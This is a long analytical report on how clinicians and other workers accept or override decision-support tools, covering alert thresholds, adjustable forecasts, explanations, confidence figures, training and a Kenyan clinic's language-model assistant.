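Raising the alert threshold spares staff 784 false alerts, but the tool misses 50 more patients. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how staff respond. If they act on half the true alerts at the original threshold, they help 85 patients. To help as many at the higher threshold, they would have to act on at least 71% of the true alerts. A hospital whose staff already act on three quarters of true alerts would help fewer patients after raising the threshold, even if staff then acted on every one.

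Switching off an unpopular alert has the same kind of drawback. Without the blood-thinner alert, Leuven would have had half as many severe warnings. But pharmacists found the 88 dangerous prescriptions by reviewing overrides of that alert, and prescribers had cancelled roughly 1,500 other orders after seeing it. Some of those orders may have been harmless, but probably not all.

A better filter can avoid much of this trade-off. An alert that appeared only when the two prescriptions actually overlapped would spare physicians who had switched drugs correctly, and should still catch the 88. Van De Sijpe and colleagues cite a study in which tailored time windows and more information about the patient raised acceptance of interaction alerts from 6.3% to 25.5%. But a filter that relies on outdated data, such as an old heart tracing, can hide a warning that the patient now needs.

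Ancker and colleagues suggest reducing repeated alerts, which made up about a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts for a typical clinician, but they didn't test this. A clinician who put off a vaccination because the patient had a fever would need the second reminder, so a sensible rule would let clinicians postpone an alert as well as dismiss it.

### Graded interruption

Another approach is to interrupt people only for serious problems. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* explains that pop-ups can prompt immediate action but may tire users, while a score on a dashboard interrupts nobody and is easier to miss.

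Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, report on a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital with three levels of alert. In 2024, its rule-based system flagged nearly 124,000 prescriptions:

- Reminder (the physician can simply continue): 1% of 52,146 prescriptions stopped.
- Warning (the physician must revise the prescription or give a reason): 54% of 68,341 stopped.
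- Mandatory (the physician must revise the prescription): 97% of 3,427 stopped.

The hospital did not assign prescriptions to these levels at random. It may well have reserved the mandatory level for the clearest errors, in which case the differences overstate the effect of the interruption. But a reminder that stops 1% of prescriptions is close to having no alert, and the missed cases would be at this level. If only 2% of the prescriptions that went through after a reminder were harmful, that would be about 1,000 harmful prescriptions in a year. A mandatory stop, on the other hand, also blocks physicians who have a good reason to override it.

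The same hospital shows how easily an acceptance rate can rise without physicians trusting the system any more than before. In April 2024, pharmacists revised the dosage rule for a children's nasal spray. The system had been flagging two to four of these prescriptions a month, and in May it flagged 3,022. Physicians withdrew or changed most of them, and the share of all flagged prescriptions withdrawn or changed rose from 22% in March to 40% in May.

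Some developers use machine learning to hide alerts that a particular prescriber tends to ignore. This could be dangerous when the prescriber is wrong to ignore them, as with most of the kidney overrides, because the software would learn to hide the alerts that person needs. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* notes that the evidence for this method, and for graded alerts, comes from single-site feasibility studies.

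### Fewer clicks and less duplicate work

Removing clicks makes good advice quicker to follow, and staff clearly want it. None of these studies measured how many cases staff would mishandle as a result. The risk depends on which clicks are removed. A one-click override saves time on the 980 false alerts in the earlier example, but if it also led staff to dismiss another 5% of the 170 true ones, they would miss eight or nine more patients. One-click acceptance risks staff following wrong advice without reading it.

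In *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, Modi (2026) argues that hospitals should remove tasks before they add a tool, because otherwise clinicians have to verify and document its output on top of their existing work. This is an opinion piece, but the Brisbane interviews support it. Choosing which tasks to remove is difficult because some duplicate work, such as a second reading of a scan, catches errors. Entering the same data into two systems doesn't help patients, and an organisation can stop doing it without missing a case.

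Suppose radiologists working alone would find 160 of the 200 patients with the complication, and the tool would find 170. If their mistakes were unrelated, the two together would find 194. If radiologists read only the scans the tool flags, they would save a great deal of time but find at most 170 patients, at least 24 fewer than the two together. The loss would be smaller if radiologists and the tool tend to miss the same patients, which a hospital can check in shadow mode. Until it has checked, it can reduce the staff's workload during a pilot by giving them fewer cases rather than dropping the first reading.

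## Letting users adjust the recommendation

In the admissions experiment, people had to use the model for every forecast or for none, and most who had seen it make mistakes rejected it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

### The test-score experiment

In the first study, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted the percentiles of 20 real high-school students on a standardised maths test. They had nine facts about each student. A statistical model used the same facts, and the researchers told participants that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Accurate forecasts could earn a participant up to $5. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions:

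- No changes: participants used the model for all 20 forecasts or worked alone. 32% chose the model.
- Small changes: those who chose the model could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. 76% chose it.
- Ten replacements: those who chose the model could replace up to 10 of its 20 forecasts with any figure. 73% chose it.
- Free use: everyone saw the model's forecasts and could use them as much as they liked, so there was no choice to make.

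People who chose the model changed its forecasts less than they were allowed to. Those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 4.7 on average, and only 39% of those who could replace ten forecasts replaced all ten.

Another study, with 816 online participants, varied how much people could adjust the model's forecasts. The share who chose to use the model was 47% when they could not change it, 71% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5, and 68% with a limit of 2. A change of 2 percentiles can do little to correct a model with an average error of 17.5. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the result but cared much less about how much they had.

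### Where the gain in accuracy came from

In the first study, all three groups that could change the model's forecasts were more accurate than the group that could not. They did better because more people in those groups used the model, not because of the changes they made.

Letting users adjust a model can increase its use without improving accuracy. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,040 online participants and the airline task, in which people rank US states by passenger numbers. Allowing ten replacements raised the share who chose the model from 47% to 77%, but that group was no more accurate than the one that could change nothing. Some participants used their replacements to enter estimates far from the model's.

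In one study, 818 people made a first round of test-score forecasts and then chose a method for making ten more. The study reports the average error of each method.

| Method chosen | Average error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
| Own forecasts, without the model | 24.5 |
| Model, changed freely | 20.3 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, changed by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |

The difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that small changes improved the forecasts.

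Suppose a firm has 100 forecasters with these errors. The averages below are rough because participants chose their own method. If 32 forecasters use the model unchanged and the rest work alone, as in the first study, the average error is about 22.5. If the firm allows small changes and 76 use the model, the average falls to about 19.5. If everyone used the model unchanged, it would be 18.2. Allowing small changes therefore achieves most of the possible improvement when staff would otherwise refuse the tool. If they would use it anyway, allowing small changes would help little, and allowing unlimited changes would make the forecasts worse.

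The same study also suggests that letting people adjust forecasts reduces the loss of confidence after errors. In the first round, the researchers randomly decided who could change the model's forecasts. Everyone then learned how far off the results had been. Only the people who had to use the model unchanged became significantly less satisfied and less confident. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to make changes chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. How people react to errors may matter more for a pilot than their initial choice, since staff will see the tool make mistakes.

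### Bicycle rentals, share prices and the size of the effect

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the experiment with a new task. They asked 280 people online to use facts such as the temperature and the time of day to predict how many bicycles customers would rent in a given hour. Average demand was 190 bicycles, and the model's average error was about 80. The model was chosen by 51.1% of participants when they could not change its predictions, and by 73.9% when they could adjust each one by up to 50 bicycles.

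Average error was 128.3 bicycles in the group that could not change the predictions, 109.5 in the group that could make limited changes, and 100.0 in a group that saw every prediction and could change it freely. The last two figures were not significantly different. Half of the participants also saw charts of how the model used each fact, but the charts did not significantly affect choice or accuracy.

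Of the 280 participants, 68 beat the model, and 67 of those had access to its predictions. For many of them, luck is a simpler explanation than the one Bohlen and colleagues suggest, which is that people can find and correct a model's shortcomings. Someone who nudged every prediction slightly at random would beat the model almost half the time, while someone working without the predictions would rarely come close to its accuracy. On average, even the people who could change the predictions freely had larger errors than the model's usual 80.

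*Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues, 2021) found a similar effect in an earlier experiment with German students who forecast share prices. The table compares the results. Its last column uses a common formula for percentages to convert each difference into standard deviations, which allows comparison with other remedies.

| Experiment | Permitted change | Chose the model without it | Chose the model with it | Effect size |
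|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst, test scores (laboratory) | 10 percentiles | 32% | 76% | 1.05 |
| Dietvorst, airline passengers | 5 ranks | 47% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Dietvorst, test scores (online) | 2 to 10 percentiles | 47% | 70% | 0.53 |
| Gubaydullina, share prices | €5 | 44% | 69% | 0.57 |
| Bohlen, bicycle rentals | 50 bicycles | 51% | 74% | 0.55 |

People usually quote the first result, which is also the largest. An organisation would do better to expect an effect similar in size to those in the other four.

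That would still be large for this field. *Interaction Context is Key*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 32 experimental studies with 89 effect sizes, found an average effect of 0.23 for interventions against algorithm aversion. The most effective group of interventions changed the setting in which people encounter the algorithm, and had an effect of 0.55. But the examples the paper recommends from that group are telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms, so the 0.55 is not an estimate of the effect of adjustability.

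### Control over the inputs or the model

Instead of changing a forecast, users could control what information goes into the tool or which of several models it uses. Either option would appeal to an organisation that wants staff to feel in control without letting them make good recommendations worse.

Gubaydullina and colleagues tested two kinds of control over an algorithm with 157 students. Of those who could change its forecasts, 69% chose the algorithm, compared with 58% of those who could choose how much weight it gave to market sentiment (one of its four factors) and 44% of those who had no control. The researchers conclude that control over the output works better than control over an input. But with only about 50 students in each group, the 58% is not clearly different from either of the other figures.

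Another paper called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2023) compared control over the result with control over how the model was built. People became more willing to use the model when they could choose the algorithm used to train it, but not when they could change its inputs. Control over both the process and the result worked no better than control over one. The experiment only partly confirmed the original finding about changing forecasts, and the researchers warn of problems reproducing it.

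Letting users choose a model can also make them more satisfied and less inclined to adjust the forecasts afterwards, according to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024). People are often good at avoiding the worst model, though they don't always pick the best. If an organisation has already tested two or three models and found them about equally accurate, it loses little accuracy by letting staff choose.

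### Acceptance without better judgement

Letting people adjust recommendations may not help them reject bad advice. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) gave 292 online participants a choice between a recommendation from an algorithm and one from an equally accurate person. Participants preferred the algorithm 66% of the time, rising by 7 percentage points when they could adjust the recommendation. The rise may be small because the alternative was a stranger's judgement rather than their own. Participants followed the algorithm's recommendations more closely than the person's, but they were less likely to step in when those recommendations were least accurate, and the accuracy of their decisions fell.

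The experiments also differ from pilots. Participants were students or online workers, and Dietvorst and colleagues call for research with professional forecasters. Most participants also had to make a single choice for all the forecasts, as in the admissions experiment. Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz replaced this all-or-nothing measure in their study of managerial forecasting, *Not So Averse After All*.

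Small adjustments are also possible only when the recommendation is a number, such as a sales forecast that a planner can move by 5%. For yes-or-no advice, such as whether to release a defendant, the closest equivalent is letting users fully override a limited number of recommendations. The ten replacements were an example of this, and they did not reliably improve accuracy.

The biggest difference between the experiments and workplace pilots is that most workplace tools already allow overrides. Staff piloting these tools have more control than the experiments offered, so letting them adjust recommendations is not a new way to reduce their resistance. An organisation can still change how much they may adjust, and in which cases.

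### Car-parts buyers who could overrule a tool

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) measured how letting buyers override a tool's recommendations affected profit at a retailer of replacement car parts. The tool flagged underperforming products for removal from the retailer's stores. Buyers could keep a flagged product and did so more than half the time, so the power to override had not made them follow the tool.

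George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a 12-month trial in which a retailer followed its buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The trial covered more than 30,000 products.

The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. Most car parts are not new to the market, so the losses outweighed the gains. The buyers probably did better on new parts because they had information the tool lacked. The tool had no sales history for a new part, but the buyers could ask its supplier, who was already selling it to the dealers that repair cars under warranty. The researchers learned in interviews that buyers and suppliers have such conversations all the time.

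This seems to suggest that buyers should overrule the tool only on new products. But in a later trial, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let 24 merchants at a spare-parts chain change the demand forecasts that an inventory algorithm used to work out what to stock. Profitability was 4.92% higher on average than with full automation.

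The forecast is an input here only because a second algorithm uses it. In the laboratory experiments, it would have been the output. It may be more useful to compare which part of the job people changed. In the earlier trial, buyers overruled decisions about stock, while in the later one they contributed what they knew about demand and left the stocking to the algorithm. This difference could explain the opposite results, but no one has randomly assigned merchants to one kind of control or the other.

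The gains were also uneven. The most profitable tenth of products accounted for about 66% of the benefit, and the top fifth for 97%. The merchants' changes reduced profits on some low-margin products. The chain could therefore have kept nearly all the benefit by asking merchants to review only the top fifth.

### When to limit adjustments

The web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues sets out when a change improves a forecast. Call the tool's error *e* (its forecast minus the true demand) and the merchant's change *c*. The variance of the final error is

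var(*e* + *c*) = var(*e*) + var(*c*) + 2 cov(*e*, *c*)

Every set of changes adds some noise of its own, var(*c*). The changes help only if they go against the tool's errors strongly enough to make up for it, which means that cov(*e*, *c*) must be below −½ var(*c*). In the trial, the merchants' changes added about 2,361 to the variance and removed about 4,130, a net improvement of about 1,768. (The formula leaves out any steady tendency to forecast too high or too low, which the merchants' changes hardly affected.)

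This also explains why small adjustments add little error. Suppose a tool's errors have a standard deviation of 20 units, and a user who has no information beyond the tool's makes random changes. If the changes have a standard deviation of 5 units, that of the errors rises only to about 20.6. If the changes have a standard deviation of 20 units, it rises to about 28.3. Limiting the size of changes therefore protects a firm well against such users.

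But the same limit also stops users from making justified changes when they know something the tool doesn't. The shop's buyer in an earlier section knew that a school had ordered 60 extra coats. If she could add only 10 to the tool's forecast of 100, she would still be 50 short.

Evidence from real planners suggests that this drawback is serious. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a study of supply-chain companies in which experts' large changes reduced forecasting error and their small ones were unnecessary. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved forecasts for only just over half of products. Upward changes were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward changes typically improved them, particularly when they were large. A tight limit would have allowed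 many of the useless changes and blocked some of the best ones.

A limit on the size of changes makes most sense where staff and the tool have the same information, as in the laboratory. Where staff have information the tool can't access, a better rule might be to disallow small changes and allow a large one when the user can name the missing fact. None of these experiments tested that rule, and it could lose the increase in acceptance that seems to come from allowing even a change of 2 percentiles. A pilot could test the rule on half of its users if it logs both the tool's original figure and the final one.

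## Explanations, accuracy figures and training

Adjustable recommendations give staff some control over a tool's output. A more common proposal is to help staff understand that output. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) make the usual argument that clinicians may not trust even an accurate tool without clear explanations. If this is right, a tool that explains its recommendations should meet less resistance.

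The evidence mostly supports this claim for trust but is much weaker for decisions. Some kinds of explanation make people accept more wrong advice.

### Reasons, confidence and track record

A tool can come with three kinds of information:

- Reasons: why it made this recommendation, such as the part of a scan that set off a warning.
- Confidence: how sure it is of this recommendation, such as 90%.
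- Track record: how often it has been right on similar cases.

Knowing a tool's track record can improve decisions even if nobody understands how the tool works. Suppose a tool is right in 720 of 800 routine cases (90%) but only 80 of 200 unusual ones (40%). A professional working alone is right in 75% of cases of either kind, or 750 in all. If she always follows the tool, she gets 800 right. If she follows it on routine cases and relies on herself for unusual ones, she gets 870. She can do this only if she knows the tool's record on each kind of case and has a fair idea of her own. The tool's reasons would help her as much only if she could tell from them which recommendations are wrong, which is harder.

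### What explanations do to trust

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews the clinician's perspective on explanations. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. Only six studies measured safety. Two found an improvement, two found harm, and the other two found mixed results or no effect. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* covers another 20 studies, none of which tested whether explanations changed clinicians' decisions.

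Individual studies show the same rise in trust. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists trusted the AI more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when it provided explanations. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* describes a study in which clinicians rated a sepsis treatment tool as more useful when it included explanations. An organisation that judged its pilot by a satisfaction survey would therefore conclude that explanations work.

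But confidence can rise without accuracy improving. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with its explanation too. They got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% with the answer and 48.8% with the explanation, while their confidence increased. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 16 clinicians, who were more confident with an interpretable tool than without AI but not significantly more accurate. With so few clinicians, the study could easily have missed an improvement in accuracy. Still, a doctor who becomes surer of a wrong diagnosis has less reason to ask a colleague or order another test.

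Explanations can mislead, partly because many tools generate them with a separate method after making the prediction. Rahman and colleagues point out that such a method can produce convincing reasons for a wrong prediction, and that two methods can give different reasons for the same prediction.

### Product allocators at Tapestry

In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) tested the common claim in a field experiment at Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach and Kate Spade. The participants were employees doing their normal work of deciding how many units of each product to send to each store.

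In *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, Brown reports that for half of the decisions, allocators received recommendations from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of data along with information such as promotions and holidays, and the allocators couldn't follow how it calculated them.

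In one retail study, professionals making stock decisions accepted more recommendations from a model they couldn't follow than from a simple one, in situations where the two performed about equally well. When they overruled the simple model, stores ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and took in less revenue.

The researchers also held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom were decision makers. They attribute part of the result to "overconfident troubleshooting", in which people reject a recommendation because they think they understand a complex process better than they do. Suppose the simple model weights the last three weeks' sales at 50%, 30% and 20%, starting with the most recent week, and a store sold 10, 8 and 4 bags in those weeks. The model forecasts about 8. An allocator can see that the 10 pushed the forecast up, decide that it was a fluke, and send 5 bags instead.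 She can't trace the machine-learning model's forecast to one week's sales and override it for that reason.

The other part of the explanation is that allocators knew their peers had helped to develop and test the machine-learning model. The researchers think both conditions were needed to raise acceptance, so the experiment doesn't show that a firm could reduce resistance just by hiding how a tool works. The models also used different amounts of data, and allocators may have preferred the one that used more. Accepting the machine-learning model's advice improved results because the model was good. Results would have been worse if allocators had been as willing to follow a bad model that nobody could question.

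Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people must understand a tool before they will follow it. In earlier experiments, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) also found that people did not follow transparent models more closely, and that transparency made a model's large errors harder to spot.

Knowing what a tool leaves out seems more useful than knowing how it calculates. In the demand-forecasting experiments described earlier, people made smaller errors once they knew which factors the algorithm used, although they didn't know how it used them. Knowing the factors lets an allocator recognize when she has information the tool lacks, without encouraging her to redo its calculations.

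### Radiologists and three formats of advice

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, tested explanations written by a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and at least one scan. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three formats of advice from GPT-4:

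- Standard output: one diagnosis, with little or no explanation.
- Differential diagnosis: the five most likely diagnoses in order, with a short justification for each.
- Chain of thought: one diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning.

GPT-4's mistakes were left in. The ranges in the table show how adherence varied depending on whether the explanation was correct. For the differential diagnosis, the figures refer to the first diagnosis on the list.

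| | Standard output | Differential diagnosis | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases GPT-4 got right, out of 20 | 15 | 13 | 16 |
| Adherence when GPT-4 was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Adherence when GPT-4 was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses were more than twice as likely to end up with GPT-4's wrong diagnosis as those who saw a single one. The share of right advice they accepted and the share of wrong advice they rejected added up to between 95% and 124%, compared with at least 150% for the other two formats. The list seems to have left them little able to tell good advice from bad. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so people stop looking for other diagnoses.

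Step-by-step reasoning didn't make radiologists more likely to follow wrong diagnoses, and those who received it were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Neither of the other formats produced a clear improvement.

These differences may not be due to the formats themselves. GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven cases per format, and not always in the same ones, so its wrong diagnoses may have been more convincing in some formats than in others. The researchers didn't record the radiologists' diagnoses before showing them GPT-4's, so some radiologists may have made the same mistakes independently. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, which would help its users whether or not they read the reasoning. The advantage of this format remained after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's accuracy. But it disappeared when the researchers kept only the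 cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, though this restriction removes many informative cases.

GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists in this experiment, so even those who received the best format would have done better by always following GPT-4's advice.

### Skin images, laypeople and physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared laypeople with doctors in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same main figures for the published version.

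In the first experiment, 623 laypeople judged whether 12 skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. For each person, the AI was right about ten images and wrong about two. Everyone saw the AI's answer, and the researchers randomly varied what came with it. The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy changed with the AI's help.

| Shown with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
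|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map of the image | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations, which came from a language model, made people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong. Compared with showing confidence only, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If *p* is the AI's accuracy, a written explanation improves the average result only when

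4.8*p* > 6.5(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be above about 58%. This AI was right 83% of the time, so the explanations paid off overall. They would have done harm with a tool that was right half the time. They could also do harm with this one if its errors were mostly missed melanomas, because a missed cancer matters far more than an unnecessary visit to a doctor.

Xu and colleagues classify people as overly deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. These people were less accurate than the others before using AI (65.8% against 72.5%), but the two groups did about equally well with it. Both would have scored 83% by always following the AI, so deferring to a good tool is not obviously a mistake for someone with no medical training.

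The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians the much harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph. Without AI, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. Accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points with the AI's answer and confidence, and by 17.7 points with a written explanation. The difference between these two gains could be due to chance. Wrong AI advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy in any format, and the researchers conclude that their expertise protected them.

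This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. If a physician replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one, the AI would have misled her without changing her score. Better support for the conclusion comes from medical students, who did the same task and relied on the AI more than the physicians did. Written explanations also brought the physicians' confidence closer to their actual accuracy, which could help them decide when to refer a patient.

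*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased predictions made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and standard explanations did not prevent this.

### Explanations that clinicians seldom open

Explanations can't help or mislead professionals who don't read them. In *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (Bolton, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), 42 UK clinicians judged from case descriptions whether 12 patients could switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. They received AI advice for some of the patients and could open a page explaining it, but did so only 9% of the time.

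The clinicians seldom read the AI's explanations but still often rejected its wrong advice, so they must have relied mainly on the patient's details and their own knowledge. When the advice changed their decisions, it mostly made them more cautious about switching. They had volunteered for a study and had no ward to run, so staff in a pilot may open explanations even less often.

The 14 Australian intensive care clinicians in Rahman and colleagues' study offered a possible reason. They said that explanations help most with complex or unfamiliar cases and with junior staff, and that accurate predictions matter more than accurate explanations. The researchers conclude that explanations are important for establishing trust at first, but matter less as people learn from experience whether a tool is useful.

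That is plausible, but the researchers interviewed each clinician only once. None of the 14 had used an AI-driven decision tool at work, so they were predicting how their trust would develop. The alerts they discussed were also all correct, so the interviews can't show whether explanations would have helped them notice a false one.

It makes sense for a pilot to offer optional explanations, because they take users little time. A log of who opens them, and in which cases, would show whether they are worth improving. If staff open them mainly when they disagree with the tool, the explanations could be useful even if the overall open rate is low.

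### Overrides that no clinician made

*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) seems to provide direct evidence that transparency reduces resistance. It reports override rates of 73.9% for AI diagnoses with minimal transparency, 49.3% with moderate transparency and 14.9% with the highest level.

But these overrides came from a formula, not from clinicians. The researchers had a language model diagnose 6,689 past cases of heart disease and rate the clarity of its own explanations. The formula then scored each diagnosis on its similarity to the one in the hospital's records, its length, and the model's stated confidence. Any diagnosis that scored below a threshold counted as overridden.

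The threshold was 0.55 for high transparency, 0.65 for moderate and 0.70 for low. A diagnosis that scored 0.60 therefore passed if the model had rated its own explanation as clear and failed otherwise. The link between transparency and overrides is partly built into the formula, and it reveals nothing about how doctors behave. (The paper also gives the minimal-transparency figure as 99 of 157 cases, which is 63%, not 73.9%. The totals elsewhere would fit 116 cases, so the misprint may be in the count.)

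### Showing how sure the tool is

A confidence figure could help people follow a tool selectively if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of recommendations given with 90% confidence are right. Suppose a tool shows 90% confidence in 200 cases but is right in only 140. A professional who would be right in 160 of them has good reason to defer to the tool, but would make 20 fewer correct decisions by doing so.

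An organisation can check this in shadow mode by grouping the tool's recommendations by stated confidence and counting how many in each group were right. The check is especially important for language models, because their confidence scores can come from asking the model to assess its own evidence, as in Yu and colleagues' study.

People notice confidence figures, but their effect on decisions varies. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was fairly certain and 5.6 when it was not. The type of explanation affected neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

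*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people who answered questions with AI partners and found that an AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether they switched to its answer. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. This is one of the better results for explanations, probably because a user can check a cited fact much faster than a general argument. The paper also cites medical research in which AI assistance improved diagnoses more when it came with confidence scores.

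Confidence figures can also increase overreliance. Yu and colleagues cite a breast cancer screening study in which high scores made clinicians trust the AI too much and reduced their accuracy, while low scores made them slower and more cautious. A hospital may want clinicians to spend extra time on doubtful cases. Misplaced trust in cases with high scores is harder to fix, because people check those cases least.

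### Showing how often the tool has been right

Telling people a tool's accuracy doesn't guarantee they will follow its advice. The participants who got 49.8% of the difficult questions right when shown the AI's answer had read that it was right about 76% of the time. They could have scored about 76% by copying its answers.

Evidence from professionals is more encouraging. *Can Providing Algorithmic Performance Information Facilitate Humans' Inventory Ordering Behaviors?* reports two field experiments with managers who order stock. Managers made better orders when they could see how well the algorithm had performed. Both favourable and unfavourable information helped, but unfavourable information helped more. The researchers found that orders improved because managers complied with the algorithm more and deliberated more.

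The benefits were largest for products with low sales and uncertain demand, and for managers who had been performing poorly. A hospital or bank can't assume the same gains, but the results come from real orders placed by people who do the job.

This seems to contradict the admissions experiment, where people who had seen the model make mistakes mostly abandoned it. One possible reason is that they had to use it for every forecast or none, while a manager can override the algorithm on one product and follow it on the next. The format of the information may matter too. *Algorithmic versus Human Advice* (You, Yang and Li, 2022) proposes that people's preference for algorithmic advice depends on whether and how they see the adviser's past performance.

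### Training and practice cases

Training can cover what a tool does, when it fails, or both. Teaching staff how to operate a tool is not enough. The IT staff described earlier had an hour of training, yet both the newest and the most experienced still rejected many correct suggestions. The child-protection workers are a more promising example. They learned where they had an advantage over the algorithm and then made better decisions with it, though their managers had also encouraged them to use it.

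Practice cases with feedback let staff see the tool succeed and fail. Eleven of the 14 clinicians whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed said that repeated use, consistent performance or outcomes influenced their trust. But a short practice session can easily mislead staff. Suppose 40 employees each practise on ten random cases with a tool that is right 80% of the time. By chance alone, about five will see it fail at least four times, and about four will see it get everything right. The first group may start the pilot by ignoring a good tool, and the second by trusting it too much.

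The organisation could avoid this by giving everyone the same practice set, in which the tool is right in eight cases out of ten. It could take the cases from the shadow-mode log and include errors typical of the tool. If most of the tool's errors involve unusual cases, staff also need to practise on enough unusual cases to learn to recognise them. In the earlier example, where the tool was right in 90% of routine cases and 40% of unusual ones, a professional who learned only that it was right 80% of the time would follow it in every case and miss the 70 extra correct decisions.

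Feedback should cover the employee's own answers as well as the tool's. An employee who knows the tool is right in 80% of cases but believes she is right in 90% will keep overriding it, and more information about the tool won't change her mind. If she records her own answer before seeing the tool's, 10 or 20 practice cases can at least show her how often she and the tool disagree and which of them tends to be right.

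## Active deployment in Kenyan clinics

Researchers usually test one remedy for resistance at a time, but Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, combined several in routine care. Four studies have tracked how its staff used its AI tool.

### A tool that clinicians had to ask

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship but no medical degree. In February 2024, Penda added a button called AI Consult to its patient-record system. Clinicians could click it to request a short summary or a full review of the case, and one of OpenAI's language models (GPT-4o by that summer) returned written advice.

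Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use of the tool rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) reported in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that use reached about 60%. In interviews, some clinicians said they had at first feared that the tool would replace them. Others complained about a slow network or recommendations for drugs that aren't available in Kenya. Many skipped the tool when a case looked familiar.

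That last habit shows a basic weakness of any tool that runs only on request. A clinician who is confidently wrong has no reason to press the button, so the tool never checks some of the cases where it could help most.

Clinicians often did not act on the tool's advice even when they had asked for it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians assess 1,469 records from July to September 2024, all from visits in which the clinician had asked the tool for a full review. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing in response. In 362 records, the clinician carried on with a risky plan despite helpful guidance from the tool.

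The advice was actively harmful in 115 records (7.8%), most often because it recommended an unsuitable drug, and clinicians followed it at least partly in 67 of them (58%). When their own first notes had put a patient at risk, the advice led them to remove or reduce the risk only 22% of the time. Taken at face value, they accepted 22% of the good advice and rejected 42% of the bad. These two rates add up to 64%, well below the 100% expected if clinicians had switched at random.

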